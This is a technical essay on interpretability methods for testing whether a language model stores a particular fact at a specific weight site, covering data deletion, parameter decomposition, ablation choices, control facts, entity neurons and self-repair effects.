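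For the facts that disappeared, the researchers tested whether influence methods would rank the deleted sentences highly. At most 26% of the top ten sentences named both entities in the Wikipedia model, and at most 35% did in the other. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to scaling every gradient to the same length. Like the weather and height pages in the table above, sentences that name one entity may strengthen a likely answer, or the representation of the subject, without linking the two entities. The models were small and the team used one random seed, but the results are a strong reason not to assume that the documents ranked as influential are the ones that taught the fact.

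Removing a fact by deleting its training data doesn't show where the model stored it. If deleting a set of pages makes the model lose the Seattle fact, that result is equally probable whether layer 16 or layer 17 stored it. The researcher can learn more by comparing the weights at the candidate site in the models trained with and without the pages, as with two checkpoints. This works best if the models are nearly identical, because separate training runs can represent the same city by different vectors. Leaving the pages out of a few late updates and replaying the remaining steps would keep the models more similar than full retraining would.

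The result can also depend on when the researcher tests the model. Chen, Luo and Pan removed up to 10% of training examples to test their method on attention heads that copy repeated text. Removing the most influential examples suppressed the heads or delayed their formation, while removing random examples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in both cases. A model that lacks a fact soon after the deletion could likewise learn it later from other text, so the researcher should test more than one checkpoint.

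### Facts that no document states

Some facts may have survived deletion because the filter missed a statement of them. If a page names the tower in one sentence and gives its city in the next, a search for sentences with both names would miss it. But models also answer correctly about facts that their training text never states. Chang and colleagues found a case in which the question asked for a man's native language and the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a reasonable guess. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Christoph and colleagues, whose models recalled some facts even though no matched text mentioned the subject and object together.

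Such an answer can arise in several ways, which affect a storage claim differently. The model may guess from a name or from the most common answer, in which case it may hold no association for that subject. It may combine two stored facts, such as that the Space Needle is at Seattle Center and that Seattle Center is in Seattle. No single site then needs to link the tower directly to the city, although disabling either association would break the answer. Training may also have created the direct link even though no text stated it. If a travel page describes the Space Needle and later contains the sentence "Seattle hotels are expensive in July", predicting the word "Seattle" in that context can add a pair that connects the tower to the city.

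A researcher could separate these possibilities by deleting different groups of documents. If the model combines two facts, it should fail after the removal of either the pages that place the tower at Seattle Center or the pages that place Seattle Center in Seattle. The update from the first group should also add a value for Seattle Center, rather than Seattle, under the tower's key. If the model is guessing, it should give the same answer for an invented landmark with a similar name.

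The safest fact to start with is one that the model loses when specific documents are removed from the training data but keeps after matched random deletions. The researcher can then use those documents to identify the training steps, keys and values to look for at the site. If the model still gives the answer after every deletion, the researcher should first establish whether it holds the association at all.

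## Decomposing the weights at the candidate site

Suppose the evidence so far points to the second MLP matrix at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL. This matrix has about ten million entries and contributes to almost every prediction the model makes, so it is too large a unit for locating one fact. Single neurons are too small, because superposed facts are spread over many of them. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for finding better units by splitting a trained model's weight matrices into parts, called parameter components, according to how the model uses its weights.

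The two-fact matrix from earlier shows what such a method has to find. The version that recalls both facts exactly has rows (1, 1.75) and (2, −0.25). The table gives two ways to split it into rank-one parts. Each part is the outer product of a vector it writes and a direction it reads.

| Split | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | Writes (1, 2), reads (1, 0) | Writes (1.75, −0.25), reads (0, 1) |
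| By fact | Writes (1, 2), reads (1, −0.75) | Writes (2, 1), reads (0, 1.25) |

In both splits, the parts add up to the matrix. In the split by neuron, the Colosseum's key, (0.6, 0.8), activates both parts, and the matrix needs both to return Rome. In the split by fact, each landmark's key activates one part and gets exactly zero from the other, so a researcher could delete the Seattle part and the matrix would still return Rome for the Colosseum.

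The parts of a useful decomposition should therefore add up to the original weights, and the model should need only a few of them on any one input. Removing any combination of the others should not change the output. Each part should also be simple, since otherwise the whole model, taken as a single part, would meet the other requirements.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, turned these requirements into a training objective. Two earlier versions of the approach worked mainly on toy models. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) used parts as large as the whole model, and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced them with rank-one parts and tested them by random ablation, meaning partial or complete removal. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches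 for the most damaging ablation. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ, where Δ is whatever the parts leave over. They allow more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, because superposed storage can fit more key–value pairs than dimensions.
2. A second network learns to estimate each part's causal importance, g, at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the part there, and 0 means that it doesn't.
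3. They multiply each part by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays whole, while a part with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. The remainder Δ counts as unneeded everywhere.
4. They run the model with the masked weights and penalise any difference from its original predictions. Some runs use random values of r, and others use the most damaging values that an optimiser can find.
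5. Further penalties keep the importance values low and discourage parts that the model needs very often. The second of these helps to separate unrelated computations that would otherwise share a part.

Each part is a candidate key–value pair, in which V is the key and U is the value. For an input x, the part outputs the vector U multiplied by the number Vᵀx. V need not equal the subject's key. In the split by fact, V for the Seattle part is (1, −0.75) rather than the subject's key, (1, 0), because the second number cancels the overlap with the Colosseum. A part at layer 17 would support the storage claim only if its V responded to the Space Needle and few other subjects, and its U made "Seattle" more likely.

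Random ablation alone can miss serious faults. Suppose a bad decomposition contains two extra parts that respond to the Space Needle, one writing (4, 0) and the other (−4, 0). They cancel, so removing both changes nothing. Removing only the second changes the output from (1, 2) to (5, 2), which scores 9 for Seattle and 12 for Rome, so the answer becomes Rome. If the two parts shrink by independent random amounts, the answer changes in only 28% of cases, whereas an adversarial search finds the damaging combination directly.

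However, requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 500 unneeded parts each add 0.01 to some output and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Random ablation typically moves the total by about 0.1, but an adversary that removes only the subtracting parts moves it by 5. Superposed facts could interfere with one another in this way even when the model makes no real use of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it can't exploit the noise in each text.

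VPD has been applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition started with 38,912 parts across 24 matrices. About 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. Most of the parts in the attention query and key matrices had weight in every head, so single heads would probably have been the wrong units too. With all the parts in place and the remainder removed, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Random ablation raised it to 2.84, which the original model had reached about 27% of the way through training.

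The worst cases, found by adversarial search, were much worse. The researchers measured them by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so large that tokens the original model favoured had almost no probability left. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think their decomposition has too little.

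One of their examples shows why this matters for a claim about a few weights. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for a small set of parts that could produce this answer found six. Keeping only those six raised the probability to 0.895, and they still produced "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". But under the worst ablation of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took such ablations into account kept 150 parts, and even then the worst case lowered the probability to 0.443. The six parts are therefore sufficient when all the others are removed, but they fall far short of fully explaining how the model reaches the answer.

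### The search for a part that holds a fact

None of the VPD case studies shows a part that stores a subject–relation–object fact. They cover attention to earlier tokens, phrases such as "there is", pronouns, closing brackets and emoticons. The closest example is the route from "princess" to "her", where several parts carry the information that the word is feminine. But this is a property of a common word, and one part on the route also responds in contexts unrelated to gender.

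The team did change one part by hand, in the second MLP matrix of the third layer. This part responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its U with a vector that favours the letter "o", and the model began to predict surprised faces. This is somewhat better evidence than an ordinary successful edit, because V came from the decomposition and they didn't adjust it to produce the new answer.

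Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with small trained updates to the same matrix. An update trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. An update trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked for that reason.

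Decomposing the whole model may be a poor way to find single facts because each fact comes up rarely. The team counted a part as in use if its average importance was above one in a million. A part that the model needed only to name the Space Needle's city would fall below this level unless the fact came up more than once in a million tokens.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what a model uses on chosen prompts. Training on those prompts alone would not determine the parts uniquely. In the two-fact matrix, a part that writes (1, 2) and reads (1, a) returns Seattle for the Space Needle's key for any value of a, but only a = −0.75 leaves the fact about Rome unchanged. The method therefore also trains on ordinary text, where the remainder is always available, and penalises any small part that the model needs there.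 On the chosen prompts, the small parts must produce the answer without relying on the remainder.

They tested this on two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers complete with "np" and "pd". These associations are close to fact triples, with numpy as the subject, its usual abbreviation as the relation and "np" as the object. In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token embeddings, the method found 248 parts. Some mattered for both lines and others for only one. Ablating the parts specific to one library left the model unable to complete that library's line but kept its predictions on other text virtually the same, with a divergence below 0.01. When the researchers decomposed the same model using only the two lines, ablating any of the parts had heavy side effects on other text.

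They then tried an edit that the decomposition had not been trained to allow. They chose two pairs of parts in block 9, one in an attention matrix and one in the second MLP matrix. Each pair had a part for numpy and a part for pandas. After they exchanged the U vectors within a pair and adjusted their scale, the model wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np". Most other predictions hardly changed, including "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts. They tried the exchange only on these two pairs.

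Of the decompositions discussed here, this one comes closest to isolating a stored fact, but exchanging the U vectors does not show what the parts contain. The exchange would have the same effect if the numpy part wrote only the identity of the library and a later layer turned that identity into "np". One could check this by testing what else the edited model predicts about each library. If it also predicts pandas functions after a line that imports numpy, the exchanged part contains more than an abbreviation.

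Both targets were also fixed strings, so the parts may matter for the import line but not when someone asks in English how programmers abbreviate NumPy. Vigouroux and Sharkey call these short sequences relatively easy targets and expect world knowledge to be harder to edit out.

### Tying the parts to activations in larger models

VPD evaluates a part of the model largely by how removing it changes the final prediction, and that effect has to pass through every later layer. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that this makes deep models hard to decompose. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns the weight parts together with features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activations. Each part is active exactly when its feature is, and the active parts have to reproduce the weight matrix's own output.

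The comparison of the methods used one matrix from each of three models. For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, this was the attention output matrix at layer 17. The test of whether a part had a coherent role used a language model as a judge. The judge received four texts that activated the part and one that activated a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the judge was right 57% of the time for parts from ASPD and 22% for parts from VPD.

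They also deleted the parts most strongly linked to a chosen feature and measured how well the effect was confined to that feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as well confined as when they deleted random parts, but with VPD it was only 0.9 times as well confined. Even with ASPD, the change in the target feature was only 0.053 times the change in the others.

VPD may have performed poorly partly because its developers had designed and tuned it for a small model that they decomposed in full. Cao and colleagues tried more favourable thresholds for VPD, but its score on the larger models stayed near chance.

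ASPD achieves its scores by dropping two of the requirements set out above. Its parts don't have to add up to the weights, and its training doesn't ablate unneeded parts. When the researchers added these requirements as training objectives, the results were mixed or worse. An ASPD part can therefore reproduce what a matrix does on typical text without being a piece of the matrix. If a researcher subtracts such a part and the model stops answering "Seattle", the subtraction may have cancelled the answer without removing anything that the model's training put in the matrix.

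The closest example to a stored fact comes from GPT-2 small, where the team decomposed all 72 matrices. At layer 7, a part that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox passes its output to another part, which writes features related to news in general. Together they link named organisations to a category, but both parts are used for several organisations, so neither stores a fact about only one of them.

### Sorting directions by curvature

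In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) decompose a weight matrix W without training a second network. They start from the two small matrices of K-FAC, the curvature approximation described earlier. Each pair of a main output direction u and a main input direction v defines a rank-one part. The number uᵀWv is the amount of that part in W, and in these amounts the parts add up to W exactly.

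The researchers sort the parts by how sharply the average loss curves along them. Parts that the model uses for many texts have high curvature, while a part that is crucial for only a few texts has low curvature on average because it makes no difference to the rest.

The two-fact matrix suggests why low-curvature parts could matter for facts. For the inputs alone, its main directions are (2, 1)/√5, with a strength of 1.6, and (1, −2)/√5, with a strength of 0.4. Both landmarks' keys have the same component along the first direction, so only the second distinguishes them. Removing the second makes the matrix return (1.5, 1.5) for both, the average of Seattle and Rome. Recall of both facts then fails, although neither direction stored either one.

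The team edited layers 23–25 of OLMo-2 7B in this way, keeping the parts that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. They then compared the edited model with the original on several kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original performance retained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from the weights | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
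| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model could still answer when given a source text, so the edit seems to have damaged recall more than the ability to handle questions. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on other relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. The relations that lost the most accuracy were roughly the less frequent ones, though the frequency ranking came from an earlier OLMo model and measured frequency only indirectly.

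These results suggest that rarer facts rely on directions that few texts use. They don't show where any one fact is stored, because the edit removed a large share of the parts in three layers at once. Arithmetic also suffered more than factual recall, so a task's sensitivity to the edit doesn't show that the removed parts store facts.

### Engrams

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for its counterpart in neural networks by turning four criteria from memory research into constraints on a weight matrix. In the table, W₀ is the matrix before learning and W₁ is the matrix afterwards. X₊ contains the layer's inputs for the target memory, X₋ contains its inputs for everything else, and E is the engram.

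| Criterion | What it requires of a trace | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | It belongs to the target memory and to no other | EX₋ = 0 |
| Reactivation | It brings back the internal states that learning produced | Match the layer's own output, before the nonlinear function |
| Sufficiency | Adding it to an untrained network creates the memory | (W₀ + E)X₊ = W₁X₊ |
| Necessity | Removing it from the trained network erases the memory | (W₁ − E)X₊ = W₀X₊ |

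The last two constraints are the same equation, EX₊ = (W₁ − W₀)X₊. In a brain or a whole network, a trace can be sufficient without being necessary, for example if a second copy remains after the first is gone. Within a single linear layer, a trace that meets either condition also meets the other, so the formula can't be used to detect such cases.

Usually no matrix meets all the constraints exactly. Minimising the total squared error gives

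E = (W₁ − W₀) S₊ (S₊ + S₋)⁻¹, where S₊ = X₊X₊ᵀ and S₋ = X₋X₋ᵀ

with a pseudo-inverse where the ordinary inverse doesn't exist. The factors after W₁ − W₀ act as a filter. Along a direction that only the target inputs use, the engram keeps the whole weight change. Along a direction where the target inputs account for 1% of the total squared strength, it keeps 1%.

Kwon and colleagues set W₀ to zero in their experiments because they assume that random starting weights contain almost no relevant structure. The engram is then a filtered copy of the trained weights, and they can calculate it without gradients or further training. In the two-fact matrix, with the Space Needle as the target and the Colosseum as the reference, the formula returns exactly the Seattle part of the split by fact. Swapping the two gives the Rome part, and the two engrams add up to the matrix.

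In their most detailed example, they trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes such as cats, and calculated an engram for each class. Removing one class's engram reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on the other nine largely intact. Because engrams can be added together, the researchers could remove any combination of classes without recalculating anything. They extended the method to datasets with 100 and 1,000 classes and to language models with billions of parameters.

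This is evidence of necessity and specificity for a category that thousands of images share. An engram is much weaker evidence that a layer stores a particular fact. For a single key k, the engram is the outer product of Wk and (S₊ + S₋)⁻¹k. Subtracting it is the same, up to scale, as a ROME edit with a target value of zero, provided both use the same sample of keys. It therefore shares ROME's main weakness as evidence, which is that it works on any matrix. The method also computes an engram in every layer, so finding one at layer 17 gives no reason to prefer layer 17 to layer 16.

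Setting W₀ to zero also makes it harder to isolate a fact, because the engram then includes whatever the layer writes on the target inputs but not on the reference inputs. That could be the Space Needle's identity or height as well as its city. A storage study could instead use two checkpoints, from before and after the model learned the fact, and include other questions about the tower among the reference inputs.

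### How to judge a decomposition

One check is to repeat the decomposition from a different random start. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each vector in one run with the most similar vector in another and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The averages were 0.52 for V and 0.48 for U, up from about 0.13 before training. For complete parts, which pair a V with a U, the average was 0.28, up from 0.01.

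The last figure, which is fairly low, is the most relevant because the storage claim depends on that pairing. But it is an average over all the parts, and a few could recur almost exactly while most do not. The claim about the Space Needle depends on whether its own part recurs. Agreement was stronger in the targeted decomposition of the two import lines, which Vigouroux and Sharkey first checked on the four-layer VPD model. When they decomposed each line separately, 69 of the 77 parts from the joint decomposition recurred.

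A researcher could also test the decomposition on new phrasings by fitting it to some questions about the tower and reserving others. The same part should be necessary for answering both sets, but not for answering questions about other landmarks. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with one invented part per training text, each constructed to give the model's output on that text. It would reproduce every training example perfectly but contain no information about how the model works, and testing on reserved questions could guard against it.

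The researcher should also ablate the supposedly unneeded parts adversarially, as in the princess example. If the Seattle part gives the right answer only while some of those parts stay in place, the claim has to include them too.

More than one decomposition may pass these checks equally well. Every split that adds up exactly to the matrix gives the same output for the Space Needle's key, so we can't choose between such splits from the output alone. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists and suspect that there may be a space of equally faithful ones. They care more about faithfulness than about agreement between runs.

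Cao and colleagues reply that activations narrow the choice because they show which directions the model uses. This rules out many splits, but the result still depends on the text sample and on how many features the method may learn. The engrams that Kwon and colleagues present as unique are unique only for a given set of reference inputs. If we use (0, 1) as a reference input in place of the Colosseum's key in the two-fact example, the Space Needle's engram changes from (1, −0.75) to (1, 0). Removing this new engram would change the output for the Colosseum from (2, 1) to (1.4, −0.2).

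A storage claim requires the acceptable decompositions to agree that some part of the site responds to the subject, writes the object, and does little else, though they can differ in other respects. A researcher can test this by running several decompositions with different initializations and penalties and reporting how many contain such a part. If an equally faithful decomposition spreads the fact over many shared parts, it would be wrong to present the single part as established.

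Agreement of this kind still wouldn't show that the part is the only store. If layers 16 and 17 can each supply "Seattle", the pressure to keep importance low favours marking only one as needed, since the model can still answer without the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that redundant mechanisms can disappear from a decomposition for this reason. A part marked as unneeded may therefore also hold the fact.

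## Removing and restoring the candidate site

A decomposition may propose a part of layer 17 that responds to the Space Needle and makes "Seattle" more likely, but it takes an intervention to show whether the model depends on that part. Removing the part tests necessity, and adding its contribution to a run in which the model can't recall the fact tests sufficiency. Repeating both on comparable facts tests specificity. The procedure is:

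1. List questions about the tower's city that the model answers correctly, and control facts that it answers with similar confidence.
2. Remove the site's contribution and record how far the right answer's logit falls for each question and control. (A logit is the raw score that the model later converts into a probability.)
3. Run the model on a prompt from which it can't recall the fact, add the contribution that the site made in the intact run, and record how much of the logit returns.
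4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at matched control sites.

The model should be about as confident in the control facts as in the fact being tested, because the same drop in logits can lower probabilities by very different amounts. If the right answer loses 2 logits relative to its rivals, a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.93, but a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.12. If the model were much less confident in the tested fact than in the controls, general damage would look specific to that fact.

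### What to put in the site's place

A researcher ablates a rank-one part by replacing the number that multiplies its output vector:

- Zero ablation sets it to zero.
- Mean ablation uses its average over many texts.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another text, chosen at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect, such as the landmark.

Suppose a part of the model outputs 8 for the Space Needle and an average of 6 for other landmarks. Zero ablation removes all 8, including the 6 that has little to do with this tower, while mean ablation over landmarks removes only 2. If the part is specific to the tower, its average is close to zero and the two methods should agree.

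A replacement can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers need, and only this harm shows that the site mattered. Spoofing gives later layers false information, for instance by making the input look like a different landmark or unlike anything in the training data.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant value that harms the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the harm measured by the usual methods therefore came from the replacement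 value. However, when studying a single fact, if every prompt used to fit the constant has the answer "Seattle", the best constant may make the model produce "Seattle", and any site will look unnecessary.

With counterfactual ablation, the choice of prompt determines what the test removes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre changes the landmark, and using an Italian translation changes the language. Switching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" changes which attribute the model looks up. None of these isolates one fact. Changing the landmark also removes information about the Colosseum's height and age, so the researcher still needs control facts.

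### Supplying only the site's contribution

Showing that a site stores a fact requires a narrower test than causal tracing, one that restores only the site's own contribution. Even then, the site can appear to store something that an earlier layer computed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by promoting "Prize". Restoring the neuron's saved output brings back "Prize" without the head, because that output was computed after the head had copied "Nobel". A contribution saved from layer 17 could likewise contain a city that layer 10 had retrieved. One check is to restore the clean input to layer 17 while keeping the site removed. If "Seattle" returns, the site is not the only source.

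A site can also be necessary without being sufficient. If recall needs two sites together, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the results of removal and restoration depend on different quantities and that neither limits the other. In its example of redundant parts, restoring any one part flips the answer, while removing any one only halves the margin.

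The results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the best result with noise was 20.2%. For groups of attention layers centred on layers 15–23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Noise had apparently produced small effects in layers that contributed little. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports that such choices can change the interpretation, and suggests that some corruptions may push models into abnormal behaviour.

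### Control facts

Each kind of control fact targets a different rival to the storage claim.

| Control | Example | What it suggests if removal harms the control too |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, another relation | The Space Needle's height | The site holds, or gives access to, many facts about the tower |
| Same relation, another subject | The Colosseum's city | The site helps the model answer location questions in general |
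| Same object, another subject | The city of Pike Place Market | The site promotes "Seattle" whatever the subject |
| Unrelated questions and text | Arithmetic, ordinary prose | Removal has damaged the model in general |

The restoration run also needs controls. If the model answers "Seattle" when asked for the tower's height after a researcher adds the site's contribution, then the site, or the strength of the intervention, is producing that word regardless of the question. The questions about the city should also cover several formats, since the masks that Elhelo and colleagues learned affected a fact in only one format.

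### Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* applied tests of this kind to single neurons, which it calls entity cells. The researchers gave each model prompts that varied the attribute but kept the entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron's activity at the last token of the name and standardised it against 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

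stability = (mean activity)² / (standard deviation of activity)

A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, but with a standard deviation of 3 it would score 12. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate cell. For 99% of 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, this neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers.

To test whether the cell was necessary, the researchers multiplied its activity by numbers from 1 down to −3. At −3, the model's retention of facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while retention for Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automated version of this test.

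This is weaker evidence of necessity than it looks. A multiplier of −3 removes the neuron's output and also writes its reverse at three times the strength, so the reversed output could cause some of the loss. The control is also easy to pass, because a neuron that is nearly inactive for Trump stays nearly inactive when multiplied by −3. A stricter control would make an equally large change to another neuron that is just as active for Obama.

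The sufficiency test is more convincing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the internal vector at X to an average over entities, and then activated the missing entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, the right answer was among the five most probable tokens in 63.3% of cases. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's cell, the rate was 1.8%. The success rate is probably lower for entities in general, because the researchers tested only cells that had passed the suppression test and chose the best injection strength for each entity.

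Results in other model families were weaker. In the table, an entity passes the injection test if at least 30% of the answer's normal probability returns and the correct cell beats both controls by a small margin.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, entities that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
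| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo's example, suppression also harmed the control entity. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but the causal evidence in Qwen3-8B was weaker.

### Does the cell store the facts?

Suppressing an entity cell harms recall of other facts about the same subject, so the cell fails the most important control for a claim about one fact. The ranking makes this result likely because it favours neurons that respond to a name regardless of the attribute. It is still unclear whether the cell stores those facts or only identifies the subject so that later layers can retrieve them.

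If one cell restores answers about Obama's wife and his birthplace, the vector it writes either contains both attributes or identifies Obama. The injection experiment can't tell us which, because all the later layers were running and could have retrieved the attributes from his identity.

Some entities share a cell, which is some evidence that the cell helps identify the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same top cell, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Whatever distinguishes the club from the city must come from other weights. This evidence is limited because the researchers measured activity at the last token, and the names in each pair end in the same word. The cell may partly detect that word, although the Paris cell also responded to the city's name in other scripts.

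On balance, an entity cell looks more like a means of accessing facts than a store of them, which is also the study's interpretation. The cells' early position also supports this view, given the evidence from Geva and colleagues that a run of early MLPs enriches the subject vector. A direct test would repeat the injection while fixing the outputs of the later MLPs at the placeholder to their values from the average-entity run. If the answers still returned, the cell's own output would have to contain them.

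### Knowledge neurons that affect nearly every fact

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that individual facts depend on small sets of "knowledge neurons". They identified these neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, using integrated gradients. This method raises a neuron's activity in steps from zero to its normal value and adds up the estimated effect of each step on the probability of the right answer.

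Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the method to the last MLP of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons, and kept the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

Setting the 20 neurons to zero raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh argues that these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the", so removing them makes the answer that attention has already supplied more likely. When he copied their activity from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's, none of the five facts he tried transferred to the second prompt.

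These neurons influence the answer without storing it. The direction of the change is evidence against storage, though a researcher who recorded only its size would have counted it as support. The recurrence of the same neurons is further evidence against storage, because a neuron that acts similarly for Paris and Jupiter can't supply what distinguishes them.

The experiment was very small and covered only the last MLP of one 124-million-parameter model. By that layer the prediction is nearly finished, so facts stored in the middle layers would already have reached the residual stream. Balogh suggests that weight edits such as ROME's change routing rather than stored facts, but his results can't establish this for the middle layers that ROME edits.

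### When a real site looks unnecessary

Removing a site can do little harm even when the site contributes a great deal to the answer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

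Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation for a single attention head as

compensation = change in the final logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the final logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found compensation in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. Some of it was a side effect of normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size amplifies what remains. They roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

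Researchers disagree about whether the rest is a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged factual statements true or false. One or two neurons per model accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually varied the signal in these neurons from its value for one statement to its value for the opposite statement, and measured 81 directions in later layers. The contributions of 68 directions changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these moved against it. They argue that these opposing directions are counterweights that already act in the intact model, and that ablation only releases them.

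Suppose the site adds 10 to the logit of "Seattle", but removing it lowers the logit by only 3. Either a counterweight in the later layers that was subtracting 7 has stopped, or a backup that was contributing nothing now adds 7. Only a backup suggests a second copy of the fact, because it supplies "Seattle" from another source. A researcher can tell which happened by recording each later layer's contribution to the logit before and after the removal.

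Comparing direct contributions with the final change works for sites that act at the last token, but not for an MLP at the end of the subject's name, because attention has to carry its output to the answer. For such an MLP, a rise in some later contributions to "Seattle" after the removal indicates compensation. If the model still answers "Seattle" and none of those contributions rises, it was probably already relying on other sources.

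A researcher can confirm compensation by taking the components whose contributions rose after the removal and holding them at their outputs from the intact run. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead by only 0.28, from 2.57. The lead fell sharply when the researchers also held the heads identified as backups at their intact-run outputs. A test of a stored fact should not hold the heads that carry the site's own output, because their saved outputs would restore the removed fact.

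### When a wrong site looks necessary

Removing the wrong neurons can stop a model from answering any question correctly. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were highly active on four very different kinds of prompt. They found 90 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.0072% of the total by their way of counting. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. Setting 90 random neurons to zero lowered general-knowledge accuracy only from 71.3% to 70.6%.

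If researchers asked the model only about the Space Needle, they would find these neurons necessary, and comparison with random control sites would seem to confirm the result. Testing control facts reveals the error, because they fail along with the target. The wrong answers may also be incoherent, whereas a model that has lost only the tower's location might name another city.

Testing on ordinary text alone is a poor check for general damage. In Qwen3-8B, removing such neurons raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) only from 15.7 to 19.5 on web text, but accuracy fell to zero on all four tests. Using a different type of ablation may not reveal the problem either. In the Llama model, replacing the neurons' activity with its average over a response caused the same collapse as setting it to zero.

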